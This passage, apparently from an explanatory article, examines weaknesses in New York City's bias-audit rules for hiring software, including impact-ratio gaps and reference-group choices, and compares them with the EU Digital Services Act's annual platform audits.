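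Civil rights groups and researchers worried instead that the measure would miss too much. A tool could reject every applicant over 50, or every applicant who uses a screen reader, and still get perfect ratios for race and sex. An auditor could also follow the formula correctly and miss unequal treatment among the highest scorers, as in the 12-applicant example. Gerchick and colleagues want auditors to report disparities across the whole range of scores, not only at the median.

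An auditor also raised a technical objection to comparing every group with the one that does best. The auditor told Groves and colleagues that analysts traditionally choose the groups to compare before they see the data, and that choosing the reference group afterwards undermines the statistics. In the "culture fit" example, three of the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men score above the median, so their group ties for the highest rate, 75%. If the fourth had done so too, the group's rate would have been 100%, and the ratio for white men would have fallen from 0.47 to about 0.35 because of one person's score. The group is too large to exclude, at 2.4% of the sample. Auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the reference, and 54% of the published audits had a ratio above 1, which is impossible under the official definition.

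The critics are right about these defects, and the city could fix several by requiring a few more calculations. But a better formula would not have helped applicants much while employers could decide that the law didn't cover them, choose favourable data or withhold the report at little risk. Those gaps probably did more damage than the narrow measure. Still, the measure let employers meet the legal standard without learning whether their software was any good at choosing staff, and a broader audit might have prevented that.

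### Audits of large platforms in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act closes some of these gaps for very large online platforms and search engines, which must pay for an independent audit every year. The European Commission names the companies covered, so outsiders know who owes a report. The first reports came out in late 2024. Auditors check compliance with a long list of duties and give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. If the opinion isn't fully positive, they must recommend changes and a timetable, and the platform has one month to explain what it will do or why it refuses. New York's law has no similar requirements. The Act also bars auditors who have recently sold the platform other services related to the matters under audit, although the platform still chooses the auditor. The consulting firms offering these audits were not doing New York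 bias audits when Groves and colleagues held their interviews in 2023, so the two markets had little overlap. The European audits also cover duties that no single ratio can measure, such as assessing and reducing a platform's risks to elections or to children, so they leave far more to the auditor's judgement than New York's formula does.
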